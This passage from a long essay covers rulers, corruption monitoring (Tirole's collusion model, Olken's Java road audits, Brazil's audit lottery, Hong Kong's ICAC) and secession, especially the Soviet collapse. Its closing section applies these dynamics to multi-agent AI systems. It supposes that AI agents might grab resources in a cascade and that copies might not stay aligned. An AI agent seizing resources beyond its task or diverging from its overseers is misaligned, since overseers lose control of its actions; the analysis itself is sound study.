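| Debt as a share of output | 0.4 | 0.6 | × 1.5 |
| Distrust | 0.4 | 0.6 | × 1.5 |
| Ψ | 0.0077 | 0.0324 | × 4.2 |

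Nothing in the table rose by more than half, but the index more than quadrupled because the ingredients multiply each other.

The elite term also suggests why purges do little to reduce competition for long. If 300 people compete for 100 offices and a ruler shoots half the office-holders, 250 people are left competing for the same 100 offices. The ratio of competitors to offices falls only from 3 to 2.5, and 50 new competitors would restore it.

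In a letter to *Nature* in February 2010, Turchin forecast growing instability in the United States and western Europe over the following decade. He cited stagnant wages, inequality, public debt and a surplus of people with advanced degrees. American violence had also peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, so he thought another peak might be due around 2020. In 2020, he and Andrey Korotayev checked the forecast against a database of political events. They found that riots and anti-government demonstrations had become more frequent in the United States and several western European countries; in January 2021, a crowd stormed the US Capitol.

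The forecast was better than most, but "growing instability" is vague, and one success doesn't rule out other explanations, such as social media or, for 2020, the pandemic. Three peaks are also very few for inferring a fifty-year cycle, and no peak occurred around 1820. Turchin's count of American violence relies heavily on newspapers and other written reports, whose coverage changed a great deal over two centuries. He measured elite overproduction with proxies such as the number of lawyers and the cost of studying at Yale. A researcher who already knows when the unrest happened can unintentionally choose proxies that fit.

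In 2021, Turchin and his co-authors retracted a related *Nature* paper about religion and the growth of complex societies, after other researchers showed that its main result depended on how the paper treated missing data. The retraction does not refute the stress index, but it shows how easily gaps in historical records can produce a pattern. The index's formula is also flawed, because Ψ is zero for any country without public debt, however many people are competing for each office.

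### Licensing the competition

Some rulers have let factions compete under rules instead. After an assassin killed Mexico's president-elect in 1928, the outgoing president, Plutarco Elías Calles, brought the country's feuding generals and regional bosses into a single party, which held the presidency until 2000. From 1934, presidents were limited to one six-year term, so a faction that lost one succession could hope to win the next. For decades this gave ambitious politicians a better way to seek power than a coup, although elections were often fraudulent and the party's presidential candidate was murdered in 1994.

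Such rules work only if the ruler cannot easily cancel them. Meng and colleagues count a deal as power sharing only if it also ensures that the ruler would suffer for breaking it. Saudi Arabia's well-paid public jobs for citizens do not qualify, because the recipients gain no means of enforcing the bargain. A ruler could give his rivals a say in decisions through a legislature or party, but if these bodies are weak, nobody believes that he will respect them, and if they are strong, he may fear that a small concession will lead to larger ones. He could also let his rivals keep weapons, but that brings back the danger of a coup.

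Elites face a similar difficulty with courts, because they want the state to punish cheats among them but not to abuse that power. Ertürk (2019), in *Elite collective agency and the state*, argues that elites can influence this, because a state's threats are credible only if they are easy enough to carry out, and elites can make that easier or harder. Elections can help elites too. Bidner, Francois and Trebbi (2015), in *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy*, explain why some elites respect election results even where ordinary citizens have few other rights. In their model, competitive elections make a promise to share power among the elite believable.

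Douglass North, John Wallis and Barry Weingast built a general theory around this choice in *Violence and Social Orders* (2009). In what they call a limited access order, people who could start a war agree to divide up privileges such as land, trading monopolies and high office. War would destroy much of the value of these privileges, so each holder has a reason to keep the peace. The privileges are valuable only because few people have them, so the holders must exclude everyone else.

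In an open access order, anyone who meets the general rules can start a company or a political party. A politician who loses an election keeps her property and freedom and can run again. If a government hands out too many favours, its opponents can win votes by promising to end them. North and his colleagues estimated that only about 15 per cent of the world's population lived under such an order. They thought a society could reach it only after its elites had accepted the rule of law among themselves, created organisations that outlive their founders, and placed the armed forces under unified political control. China's ruling party has outlived its founders and controls the army, but its elites lack the rule of law, since no court can protect a general from Xi.

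The theory describes the two orders much better than it explains how one becomes the other. Its main examples of this change are Britain, France and the United States, and it treats the nineteenth-century United States as an open access order although women and most Black Americans could not vote. An order can therefore count as open even if fair competition is limited to people who already had access. Openness can also end quickly. In 1932, Germany had competing parties, independent courts and a large private economy. Adolf Hitler was legally appointed chancellor the following January, and by July his government had outlawed every party but his own.

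## Why does monitoring officials not end corruption?

An official can take a bribe without belonging to a faction. He only has to make a decision that matters to somebody else, such as whether a building passes its safety inspection, under a superior who cannot see how he made it. Audits, inspectors and good salaries usually reduce corruption, but few governments have come close to ending it. Monitoring costs money, and the monitors are usually officials who can take bribes themselves.

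### The price of an honest inspector

A government that employs a building inspector faces the same principal-agent problem as a pharaoh who sends out a general. The inspector's superiors have not seen the foundations, and they cannot tell whether he spent an hour on the site or five minutes. Results are a poor guide, because a badly inspected building may stand for decades and a well-inspected one may fall in an earthquake. If the government fined him for every collapse, he would want higher pay for taking on a risk he could not control. Most governments therefore pay officials a fixed salary and check on them from time to time.

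Suppose a builder offers the inspector a bribe b to approve weak foundations. Let p be the chance that the government finds out, and L what the inspector loses if it does. If he cares only about money, he refuses when

pL > b.

If an official is offered a bribe of 500 and has a 5 per cent chance of being caught, being caught has to cost him more than 10,000 to deter him. Dismissal may cost him much less than that. If he earns 12,000 a year and could earn 11,000 elsewhere, losing the job for a year costs him 1,000, and a 5 per cent chance of losing 1,000 is an expected loss of only 50.

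Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed either giving enforcers a share of the compensation that victims receive, or monitoring them and paying them enough to make the job worth keeping. In the example, the inspector's salary would have to exceed what he could earn elsewhere by more than 10,000, bringing it to over 21,000. If the government doubles the chance of detection to 10 per cent, it can halve that premium.

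The government does not have to pay the premium every year. Suppose the inspector works for two years, receives one such offer each year, and ignores interest. In the second year he has no future in the job to lose, so the government promises him a pension of just over 10,000, which he forfeits if it catches him taking the bribe. The same pension is already at stake in the first year, so an ordinary salary of 11,000 is enough. Over the two years he earns about 10,000 more than he would elsewhere, so people should be willing to pay for the post. In Becker and Stigler's scheme, the government charges them an entrance fee and recovers its costs. The fee works like a deposit that an honest official gets back when he retires.

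Few honest young people have that much in savings, though, and a government that can keep the deposits of people it dismisses has a reason to accuse them falsely. The premium also grows with the bribe. If a minister is offered 1 million for a road contract, and the chance of detection is the same 5 per cent, he must stand to lose more than 20 million to be deterred. Good salaries may keep traffic police honest, but are unlikely to be enough for the people who make the largest decisions. The threat of prison increases what a minister can lose, but only if prosecutors can prove what he did.

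The government could instead spend more on detection, but Stigler (1974) argued in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* that societies forgo complete enforcement because it is costly. If another auditor would cost 30,000 a year and prevent 20,000 of theft, hiring her would lose the government 10,000 a year.

### Inspectors who sell their silence

Tirole (1985) added a third level to the problem in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*. In his example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty. A production engineer checks a sample and reports to the owner, who cannot judge the parts himself.

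If the worker and the engineer cannot make secret payments to each other, the owner can pay the engineer a fixed salary and pay the worker according to the engineer's reports. The engineer has no reason to lie, because his salary is the same whatever he reports. The factory runs as well as if the owner had checked the parts in person.

This arrangement fails if the worker can secretly pay the engineer. A bad report costs the worker money, but the engineer earns nothing extra for making an honest one, so a small bribe is enough to keep him quiet. The owner might try giving the engineer a sum from which to pay the worker, and reducing that sum for each fault the engineer reports. The engineer then reports no faults, collects the full sum and splits it with the worker. In this extreme case the owner learns nothing, however much he pays, and would do better not to employ an engineer.

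The same problem arises when a government hires an inspector to watch a road contractor. Suppose the inspector discovers that the contractor has stolen 1,000. If the inspector reports him, the contractor must repay the 1,000 and pay a fine of 500, so he would pay up to 1,500 for the inspector's silence. The government offers the inspector 200 for each report. If the contractor offers him 800 to keep quiet, the inspector ends up 600 better off than if he had reported, and the contractor saves 700. Even if the reward were 1,400, both would gain from a bribe of 1,450. Only a reward above 1,500 rules out a bribe, because the contractor would then have to offer more than the report would cost him.

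Heavier penalties make it more expensive to keep inspectors honest. If the fine rises from 500 to 5,000, an inspector's silence becomes worth 6,000 to the corrupt official, so the reward for reporting has to rise above 6,000. A smaller reward may be enough if bribes are awkward to pay or spend. For example, if the inspector values secret cash at half its face value, a reward above 3,000 is enough.

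Much collusion involves no cash, however. Tirole expected most hidden transfers to take other forms, and cited the sociologist Michel Crozier's research on the French state tobacco monopoly. Foremen there usually sided with their workers, and managers found it very hard to get information from them about the workshops. A foreman has to work with his workers every day, so their goodwill may matter more to him than his manager's gratitude.

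Large rewards for reporting also give inspectors a reason to accuse honest people, or to demand money for not accusing them. Polinsky and Shavell (2001) analysed bribery together with these abuses. If an offender faces a $10,000 fine and splits the saving evenly with the enforcer, he pays a $5,000 bribe, half the intended penalty. A government could restore the full penalty by doubling the fine, which would raise the bribe to $10,000, unless the fine is already at its maximum. Polinsky and Shavell also warn that enforcers may switch from extorting money from innocent people to framing them, which does more harm.

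In later models, collusion is less of a problem with some kinds of evidence. *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (Kessler, 2000) showed that when a supervisor monitors effort, and can hide evidence but not forge it, the possibility of collusion need not cost the principal anything extra. A rule that inspectors must photograph foundations before approving them might help for this reason. But a builder can also pay an inspector to stay away, and then there is no evidence to hide. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguished this from paying for a false report, and found that the principal can sometimes safely ignore payments to stay away, when supervision is cheap and likely to turn up information.

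Organisations have practical defences as well. Tirole pointed out that long relationships make collusion easier, which may explain why governments use outside consultants and rotate civil servants between posts. He also thought collusion explained why so many organisations run on impersonal rules, which give supervisors less discretion to use in exchange for bribes. Each defence has a drawback. An inspector who has just arrived does not know the local builders, and a strict rule prevents sensible exceptions. A government can also hire a second inspector to watch the first, but the second can be bribed too, and the extra supervision may only move bribe money up the hierarchy.

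### Auditing village roads in Java

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested whether monitoring reduces corruption when the monitors themselves might be corrupt. In 2003, 608 villages in East and Central Java were about to surface dirt roads with sand, rock and gravel, using grants from a national programme. A village project cost about $8,900 on average, more than a typical village's annual budget. Government auditors normally checked about 4 per cent of projects. Olken randomly chose 283 villages and told them, before construction began, that auditors would certainly come and read out their findings at a public meeting.

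To measure theft, Olken sent engineers to dig ten holes in each finished road and estimate how much material it contained. Other staff surveyed local prices and asked workers what they had earned. Because some sand always blows away or sinks into the ground, the team also built four short test roads to measure how much is lost without theft. He then compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village claimed to have spent.

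In villages without the guaranteed audit, 27.7 per cent of road spending was missing, compared with 19.2 per cent in audited villages. Across his calculations, Olken estimated an average reduction of about eight percentage points, worth about $700 per village. One calculation gave only 4.8 points for the roads alone, which could be due to chance, but nine when he included culverts and retaining walls. Villages had reported prices accurately but overstated quantities, and the audits reduced the overstatement.

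Some officials seem to have found another way to profit. About 30 per cent of households in the survey had someone paid to work on the road. In audited villages, relatives of local government officials were eight percentage points more likely to have such work than in other villages, and relatives of the project's head were 14 points more likely. The auditors checked receipts and gravel but did not ask who got the jobs. Officials may instead have hired relatives because they trusted their relatives to work hard, which would have improved the road. Olken thinks favouritism is more likely, partly because officials' relatives were more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs, but he does not consider the question settled.

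Nearly a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. In the formula pL > b, p is the chance of being punished, and an audit does not guarantee punishment. The auditors reported problems in 90 per cent of the villages, but most were procedural, such as missing receipts or unrecorded bids, which made theft seem more likely but did not prove it. Prosecutions of village officials were rare anyway. The auditors do not generally seem to have taken bribes for favourable reports, since their scores matched those of Olken's independent engineers reasonably well. Punishment by voters may have mattered more than prosecution. Olken estimated that an audit reduced missing spending to about 6 per cent where the village head faced an election within two years.

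He also tried having villagers monitor the officials. His team distributed hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and attendance rose by about 40 per cent. Theft of wages fell, but theft of materials did not, so the overall effect was small. A worker who exposes stolen wages may recover his own pay, whereas exposing stolen gravel benefits everyone who uses the road. This is the same free-rider problem that keeps generals from objecting to a dictator.

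### Brazil's audit lottery

Brazil's federal government started choosing municipalities for audit by public lottery in 2003. Ten to fifteen auditors spend a week or two in each chosen town, examining accounts and checking whether schools and clinics received what the town paid for. By early 2015 the government had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities. Because the lottery had picked some towns more than once, *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) could compare towns that had been audited before with towns being audited for the first time. Since the lottery decided which towns had an earlier audit, a difference between the two groups should reflect that audit.

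Brazilian towns that had been audited in the past had 7.9 per cent fewer corrupt acts. This figure measures the effect of an audit years afterwards, when the mayor does not know whether the auditors will return. Olken's study in Java measured the effect of an audit that was certain to happen, which cut missing money by almost a third.

In a model fitted to the data, Avis and colleagues attributed 72 per cent of the reduction to fear of legal consequences. Audited towns were about 20 per cent more likely to face a police operation or see a mayor convicted, though the increase was only half a percentage point. News of audits also spread, and where a town had its own AM radio station, each audit of a neighbouring town reduced corruption there by 7.5 per cent.

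Much of the theft continued despite the audits. In a sample of audit reports, an estimated 30 per cent of the audited money had been diverted. For a typical municipality receiving 15 million reais a year from the federal government, that is 4.5 million. An audit directly saved about 355,000 of this, or an estimated 567,000 including the effect of neighbours' audits. Roughly 4 million still disappeared, if the study's assumption that the money falls in line with the number of corrupt acts is right. Audits did not measurably reduce ordinary mismanagement, such as badly stored medicine.

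Bribery of auditors probably explains little of this. Brazil recruits its auditors by competitive examination, pays them very well and sends them out in teams, much as Becker and Stigler or Tirole might have advised. The auditors also cannot choose which projects to examine. The greater weakness was the low chance of an audit, which averaged 1.3 per cent per lottery and was between about 9 and 26 per cent over a mayor's term, depending on the state. The number of lotteries varied with the federal budget, from one to seven a year.

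Regular audits can lose their effect over time. Avis and colleagues describe research on Puerto Rico which found that audit reports released just before an election reduced corruption for a while, but the effect disappeared in later rounds. Unlike Brazilian mayors, politicians there could predict when the auditors would come.

### Selling the right to collect taxes

Some rulers have given up monitoring their tax collectors and instead sold the right to collect taxes. Under this system, called tax farming, a private contractor pays the government an agreed sum and keeps whatever else he can raise from the tax. Suppose a province yields 100. Salaried collectors would steal 30 of it, and their wages and inspectors would cost another 25, leaving the king with 45. If a financier offers 60 for the right to collect the tax, the king gains 15 by accepting, even though he knows the financier expects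 to profit.

This is close to a special case in Tirole's model, in which collusion does no damage because the supervisor takes all the risk and the principal receives a fixed income. The king no longer needs to know whether the financier's clerks steal, because the financier bears the loss. But the arrangement doesn't protect taxpayers. Their collector keeps everything he raises above the fixed payment, and he has little reason to care about their prosperity after his contract ends.

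In eighteenth-century France, a company of financiers known as the General Farm leased the right to collect taxes on salt, tobacco and many other goods, usually for six years at a time. Ministers knew that the partners were growing rich and tried to recover some of the profit by charging more when the lease was renewed. They kept the system because the company also lent the crown large sums, and because replacing it with a royal service would have required thousands of reliable officials. In 1780, the finance minister Jacques Necker moved some taxes to agencies whose managers received salaries and a share of revenue above a target. The revolutionaries abolished the Farm in 1791.

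England stopped leasing customs collection to private collectors in 1671, and did the same for the excise, a tax on goods such as beer, in 1683. John Brewer's *The Sinews of Power* (1989) describes the government excise service that replaced them. Officers measured brewers' vats on fixed rounds and recorded the results, supervisors measured the vats again to check them, and the service regularly moved officers to new districts. It worked well by the standards of the time, but beer is easier to measure than most things governments tax, and the checks required a large staff.

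### How Hong Kong broke its police syndicates

Hong Kong offers the best evidence that monitoring can do much more. In the 1960s, groups of police officers collected regular payments from gambling dens, drug dealers and street traders, and divided the money by rank. In 1973, the police force's own anti-corruption office was investigating a chief superintendent, Peter Godber, who had more than HK$4 million that he could not explain. He used his police pass to get through the airport and flew to London.

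The governor, Murray MacLehose, responded in 1974 by setting up the Independent Commission Against Corruption. It brought Godber back for trial, and a court jailed him for four years. The large police syndicates collapsed within a few years. Hong Kong has long ranked among the cleaner places in Transparency International's yearly index, although the index measures only what experts and business people believe about corruption.

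The commission reported directly to the governor, so its investigators did not depend on police officers for promotion. The governor owed his post to London, not to anyone in the syndicates. Hong Kong's law also made it an offence for officials to have more wealth than their salaries could explain, unless they could account for it. This helped with the problem the auditors in Java had faced, because investigators could start with an officer's house and bank account and no longer had to prove each payment.

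The commission may also have changed what officers expected of each other. Olken cites theoretical work by Olivier Cadot in which corruption among several layers of officials can settle at more than one level. A constable caught by his sergeant can share the money if most sergeants take bribes, but he may go to prison if most are honest. A few extra inspections will not change much in a force where nearly everyone is corrupt, but a large and sudden campaign might, and the force would then be easier to keep honest.

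Even in this campaign, the government had to compromise. In October 1977, police officers protesting against the investigations broke into the commission's offices. MacLehose then announced an amnesty for most offences committed before that year. He needed the police to keep order, which gave them the kind of power over him that an army has over a ruler. The amnesty also gave corrupt officers a good reason to stop, since the commission would now pursue mainly later offences.

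Singapore reached similar results with an investigation bureau under the prime minister and high official salaries, around S$1.1 million a year for an entry-grade minister. Neither city has eliminated corruption. In 2014, a Hong Kong court jailed Rafael Hui, once the territory's second-highest official, in a case over payments from property developers. In 2024, a Singapore court jailed S. Iswaran, a former transport minister who admitted accepting valuable gifts from businessmen he dealt with in office.

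These cases show that a government can stop its officials from stealing on a large scale. But both are small, rich cities, where investigators can reach any office in an hour. Many larger and poorer countries have set up agencies modelled on Hong Kong's. In a 2004 review for the World Bank, the political scientist John Heilbrunn found few successes among them. Such an agency needs a leader who will let it investigate his friends. A ruler who keeps supporters loyal by letting them steal has no reason to allow that, and may instead use the agency to jail his rivals.

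## When do parts of a state break away?

A corrupt official would lose his income if the state disappeared. The leaders of a province may expect to do better without it, because they already have land, taxpayers and often a parliament of their own. Most attempts to secede fail, but in 1991 the Soviet Union broke up into fifteen countries even though it had millions of soldiers and the world's largest nuclear arsenal.

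### The costs and benefits of a larger state

A country of fifty million people needs one foreign ministry and one supreme court, and so does a country of five million. The larger country spreads these costs over more taxpayers, but more of its citizens will dislike the laws, official language or foreign policy they have to share. Alesina and Spolaore (1997) explained the size of countries by this trade-off in *On the Number and Size of Nations*.

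Spolaore (2012), in *The Economics of Political Borders*, gives a simple version with three equally large regions, North, Centre and South. A government has a fixed cost, which comes to f per inhabitant if one region pays for it alone. In a union each inhabitant pays only f/3, and so saves 2f/3. The Centre's preferred policies win every vote, because the North likes them better than the South's and the South likes them better than the North's. People in the two outer regions lose h from living under policies that don't suit them, so they gain by leaving if

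h > 2f/3.

Suppose f is 300 and h is 240. The union saves everyone 200, but people in the North and South would each be 40 better off alone, so they vote to leave. Each person in the Centre then loses 200. The break-up leaves one person from each region 120 worse off in total. The union benefits the three regions overall as long as h is less than f, so for some values of h below f, voters break up a union that is worth keeping.

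The Centre could pay the North and South to stay. If each of the Centre's inhabitants gave up 160 and each person in the North and South received 80, everyone would be 40 better off than under independence. But Spolaore points out that the Centre could stop paying once the outer regions had given up their chance to leave. Dictators have the same difficulty when they promise their generals a share of power. An outside guarantor can help. After separatist violence in the German-speaking province of Bolzano in the 1960s, Italy signed a treaty with Austria in 1971 that gave the province more autonomy and sent disputes to the International Court of Justice.

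A dictator who keeps whatever he doesn't spend on governing has no reason to care about h unless his subjects can threaten him. He saves money by running one government instead of three. Alesina and Spolaore therefore expected democratization to lead to secessions. They also expected free trade to increase the number of countries, because it lets a small country sell to its neighbours without being part of the same state.

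Spolaore also considers what happens if the Centre fights. In his model, each side buys weapons, and its chance of winning equals its share of all the weapons bought. The North and South together would gain 80 from winning (40 for each person), while the Centre would lose 200 from a break-up, and the chance of a break-up is 80/280, or about 29 per cent. If a foreign enemy disappears and cheaper defence reduces f to 240, the union saves each person only 160. Both sides then have 160 at stake, and the chance of a break-up rises to 50 per cent. Spolaore compares this to the Roman historian Sallust's view that fear of Carthage had held the Roman Republic together.

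### Why governments fight for land of little value

A government may want to keep a region for its resources, its position on a border or its place in the national story. Griffiths (2017) accepts all three reasons in *Who Counts?* but notes that states often fight long and costly wars over regions where none seems to apply.

*Building Reputation* (Walter 2006) argued that governments fight separatists partly to discourage other regions from leaving. Suppose a government would lose 30 if a region left and 100 if it fought a war to keep it. If no other region is likely to leave, the government should let it go. But if five more regions of the same value would follow, the government would lose 180 in total, so it would lose less by fighting, as long as the war deters the rest.

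Walter examined all separatist movements between 1956 and 2002 and found that governments were significantly less likely to accommodate a movement if their country had many ethnic groups and if the land that might later come into dispute was valuable. In her later book, *Reputation and Civil War*, she interprets Indonesia's wars in East Timor and Aceh as warnings to the country's other minorities.

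Indonesia also gives reason to doubt how well the warnings work. It invaded East Timor in December 1975, and a movement in Aceh declared independence a year later. Other regions might have rebelled too if Indonesia had been more lenient, but nobody can observe that. Bormann and Savun acknowledge that several later studies have cast doubt on Walter's argument, and they defend it only under more precise conditions.

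Using reputation as a deterrent also has a logical problem, which the economist Reinhard Selten pointed out in 1978. A government has no reputational reason to punish the last challenger, because nobody is left to deter. The second-last challenger can work this out and has no reason to be afraid either, and the same reasoning carries back to the first. Deterrence can still work if challengers are unsure how determined the government is, but then a war that goes badly may embolden them. In 1996, the political scientist Steven Solnick worried that Russia's disastrous war in Chechnya would encourage other regions by showing how much Russia lost in punishing one. No other Russian region went to war, but that may have been because few of them wanted independence.

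### How often secession succeeds

Estimates of the number of movements depend on what researchers count. *SDM 2.0* (Germann) lists 502 self-determination movements in 124 countries between 1945 and 2020, including many that wanted only more autonomy. Earlier lists had missed many peaceful movements, which made separatism look more violent than it was. *Local conditions and the demand for independence* (Griffiths and Martinez, 2021) counts only movements that demand independence and puts the current number at more than 60.

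Of 259 secessionist movements between 1931 and 2000, 56 (about 22 per cent) had some success, according to figures InsideSources reports from a dataset by Bridget Coggins. Her count includes colonies, which were often an ocean away from their rulers. Movements in provinces attached to the rest of the country probably succeed less often. Griffiths and Wasser (2019) found in *Does violent secessionism work?* that no movement in such a province has won without using institutional methods such as elections, referendums or legislatures. They found no evidence that violence helps, but the comparison is difficult because movements tend to turn to violence where the legal routes are closed.

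Successful secessions also come in clusters. More than twenty states became independent between 1990 and 2012, and most of them came out of the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia. A region seems much more likely to succeed when its neighbours are leaving too.

### Solnick's run on the Soviet state

Mikhail Gorbachev, who led the Soviet Union from 1985, wanted to revive its economy by giving managers and local officials more freedom. Solnick (1996), in *The Breakdown of Hierarchies in the Soviet Union and China*, asked why these modest reforms ended in collapse when China had decentralized much further and survived. He compared the Soviet collapse to a bank run. A bank can't repay all its depositors at once, so depositors who expect others to withdraw their money should hurry to withdraw their own. Soviet officials who managed state buildings, factories and bank accounts could likewise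 lose out if they waited while others took state assets.

Suppose an official could take over a building worth 40. His career is worth 100 to him if his organisation survives and nothing if it collapses. Let s be the chance that it survives. If a surviving organisation would dismiss him for the theft and also impose a penalty of 100, taking the building pays only if

40 − 100s > 100s,

which means that s is below 0.2. If it would dismiss him without any further penalty, he should take the building once s falls below 0.4. If it would do nothing, he should take it however secure the organisation looks.

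The thefts also affect officials who are still loyal. Solnick suggests that they use their colleagues' defections to judge whether the organisation will last, and so how likely they are to be left with nothing.

The Komsomol, the Communist Party's youth league, went through this early. In 1987 its leaders began to give local branches control of their own finances, starting with 56 large ones. By 1989 the budgets at each level of the organisation were almost completely separate. Komsomol money went into new businesses, including Menatep, which became one of the country's largest private banks. By March 1991 the league's branches in Lithuania and Estonia had closed or broken away, and the league's former leader insisted that a branch that left could claim no share of the central investments. The league dissolved itself that September. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that journalists at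 the league's own newspapers speculated that it had done so to help its leaders and commercial directors take over the assets.

In Soviet industry, managers and ministry officials turned parts of the state economy into companies that they controlled. China's leaders watched local officials more closely and continued to punish them. Before a party meeting in November 1993, they moved or retired a significant number of provincial leaders, including the party secretary of Jiangsu, the richest province. Chinese officials also had less reason to steal, because they could profit from businesses that their local governments partly owned. The comparison is imperfect because more than 90 per cent of Chinese people belonged to one ethnic group, while Russians made up only about half of the Soviet population.

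### Competing laws and unpaid taxes

The Soviet republics had had a formal right to secede since the constitution of 1924. The Estonian History Museum's *Republics versus the USSR* traces this right to an argument that Lenin won against Stalin, who wanted a stronger central authority. For decades the right meant little, because the Communist Party controlled appointments in every republic. Hahn (2015) argues in *Perestroika's Demise* that the party apparatus also tied together the army, the police and the economic ministries, and that Gorbachev's reforms therefore weakened the state by weakening the party.

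In November 1988 Estonia's parliament declared that its own laws took priority over Soviet ones. By the end of 1990 every other republic had made a similar declaration or gone further. Businesses then had to choose between two sets of rules. *Soviet Union and Republics* (Keller, 1992) describes how a federal law of January 1991 set the main tax on profits at 45 per cent. Russia charged firms under its own authority 38 per cent, partly to attract others away from federal control. In March, Gorbachev cut the federal rate to 35 per cent. This competition for taxpayers reduced the total revenue the two governments could collect.

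The republics also kept money they owed the centre. Russia paid for more than 55 per cent of central spending in 1990. That December its leader, Boris Yeltsin, cut the next year's contribution by 85 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Economy in Peril as Russia Slashes Funding* (1990). Gorbachev warned that everyone would now live by the principle of "every man for himself". Nine days later, the Los Angeles Times' *Russia's Yeltsin Says 'Budget War' Isn't Over Yet* (1991) reported that Yeltsin was offering two-thirds of the previous year's amount, still far less than the Soviet finance ministry wanted.

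In March 1991 the Soviet finance minister said that seven republics had failed to transfer taxes, and that Russia alone had kept 66 billion roubles. In the first quarter, the central government spent more than two and a half times what it received from the republics. Keller calculates that the republics passed on less than 40 per cent of the tax revenue they owed the central government in 1991, and almost nothing after August.

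He calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government does best by leaving the bill to the others, although all would be better off if everyone paid. The usual solution is an authority that punishes anyone who doesn't pay. But Keller thought the Soviet government had probably lost the power to punish even before the August coup. By then, some city districts in Moscow and Leningrad had declared sovereignty.

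Russia's part in the revolt does not fit the three-region model, in which the Centre always wants to keep the union. Russia was the largest republic and contained the capital, yet it did as much as any other republic to bankrupt the Soviet Union. One of Gorbachev's advisers thought Russia wanted to dominate the central government or even become it. Yeltsin was therefore competing for the centre's power as well as withdrawing from its control.

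### Why the army did not hold the country together

The Soviet government did use force. Soldiers killed about 20 people at a demonstration in Tbilisi, the Georgian capital, in April 1989, and more than 100 in Baku, the capital of Azerbaijan, in January 1990. In January 1991 they killed 14 people in Vilnius while seizing Lithuania's television tower. But Gorbachev denied ordering the Vilnius attack and did not go on to remove the Lithuanian government.

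He had several reasons to hold back. He disliked bloodshed and wanted Western loans. A full crackdown would also have made him dependent on generals and secret police chiefs who opposed his reforms, another instance of the guardianship dilemma. But his denials gave officers a reason to be careful, because a commander who fired on a crowd could not be sure that the politicians would defend him afterwards.

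On 18 August 1991 a group that included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the secret police, confined Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea. The next day they announced that they had taken power, and they sent tanks into Moscow. Yeltsin denounced them from the Russian parliament building, and thousands of people gathered to protect it. Commanders of the units that were supposed to storm the building, including an elite KGB force, held back, and the coup collapsed within three days. An officer's risk depended on what the others did, because he would be on the winning side if everyone attacked but might go to prison for murder if he attacked alone.

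Officers, Komsomol officials and the republics had obeyed partly because they expected the others to obey. When that expectation weakened, obedience became more dangerous or more expensive, even for those who did not object to the Soviet state. A government can therefore look secure shortly before it falls, with all its laws and weapons still in place.

Whether parts of a state break away can depend on very small differences. In the sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold model, which Solnick mentions, people join in once enough others have. Suppose ten provinces pay taxes to a capital. The first stops paying whatever the others do, the second stops once one other has, the third once two others have, and so on, until all ten have stopped. If the second province instead waits until two others have stopped, only the first ever does. An observer who did not know the provinces' intentions would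 find it very hard to tell the two cases apart in advance.

More than 90 per cent of voters in Ukraine backed independence on 1 December 1991. A week later the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus declared that the Soviet Union no longer existed, and Gorbachev resigned on 25 December.

### Nationalism, debt and the choices of leaders

Many historians give nationalism more weight than Solnick does. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had been independent until Stalin annexed them in 1940, so their people already had a reason to leave, without the example of corrupt officials. Nationalism explains well why these republics left first, but it explains much less about Central Asia, where more than 90 per cent of voters in a March 1991 referendum supported keeping a reformed union. The Central Asian republics became independent mainly because the union was collapsing.

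The Soviet government was short of money even before the republics stopped sending it revenue. World oil prices had collapsed in 1986, and by 1989 price subsidies took up a fifth of government spending. Gorbachev therefore had less to offer the republics for staying. But many governments run out of money without losing their provinces, and Keller argues that the shift of fiscal power to the republics was central to the much larger deficits of 1990 and 1991.

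The choices of individual leaders matter most in explaining why the centre stopped punishing people, which the bank-run account does not explain. Solnick argues in *Stealing the State* that the state was doomed once its servants stopped obeying orders. Stalin's officials would have expected prison or death for disobeying. Gorbachev chose to allow contested elections and to limit the use of force, and Yeltsin chose to use Russia's taxes against him. Different leaders might have kept most of the republics together for years, though perhaps not the Baltic ones.

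Solnick's account fits the Komsomol better than it fits the republics. A Komsomol official who took over a building was enriching himself, but a republic's parliament that withheld taxes could also have been doing what its voters wanted. So the same sort of cascade can begin with greed or with a popular cause.

### Czechoslovakia's negotiated division

Czechoslovakia separated into two countries on 1 January 1993 without any deaths. After elections in June 1992, the Czech leader Václav Klaus wanted rapid market reforms and a strong federal government, while the Slovak leader Vladimír Mečiar wanted slower reforms and much more independence. They could not agree on how to govern together, so they negotiated a division, which the federal parliament approved that November. Polls suggested that most people in both republics opposed the split, and the politicians never held a referendum.

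Czechoslovakia split under unusually favourable circumstances. It had only two republics, so a government in Prague had little reason to fight one to deter others from leaving. Neither republic disputed the border between them, and relatively few Czechs lived in Slovakia or Slovaks in the Czech Republic. Many Czech politicians also thought that their republic was subsidizing Slovakia and would save money by letting it go.

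The Czech and Slovak governments agreed to leave buildings and land with whichever republic they were in, and to divide most other federal property two to one, roughly in line with population. Since each side knew what it would get, neither had much to gain by seizing assets first. Money was harder to divide. The governments had planned to share a currency for at least six months, but people expected a separate Slovak currency to lose value and moved their savings to Czech banks. The shared currency lasted less than six weeks.

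## Which of these limits would apply to a single AI system made of many agents?

Ambition, fear and old age have brought down many rulers, and AI agents might have none of these. But the savers who helped to end the shared Czech and Slovak currency in 1993 acted on what they expected to happen, which did not require greed or disloyalty. AI agents without any human vices might do the same with resources they needed for their work.

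The table sorts six causes of competition inside states by whether they come from human nature or from delegation. A cause comes from human nature if it would disappear when a different kind of agent did the same jobs, and from delegation if it would affect any agents with separate jobs and separate information. The answers about AI are inferences rather than findings.

| Cause | Example from states | Where it comes from | Could an AI system remove it? |
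|---|---|---|---|
| Mortal rulers | Stalin's death reopened the contest for his place | Human nature | Mostly, though replacing an old version with a new one is also a succession |
| Enforcers with interests of their own | Hemedti changed sides in 2019 | Human ambition, but any delegate can have different aims | Only if alignment holds in every copy |
| Hidden information | Generals know more about the enemy than the ruler does | Delegation | Partly: agents with the same goals would report honestly, but somebody still has to read the reports |
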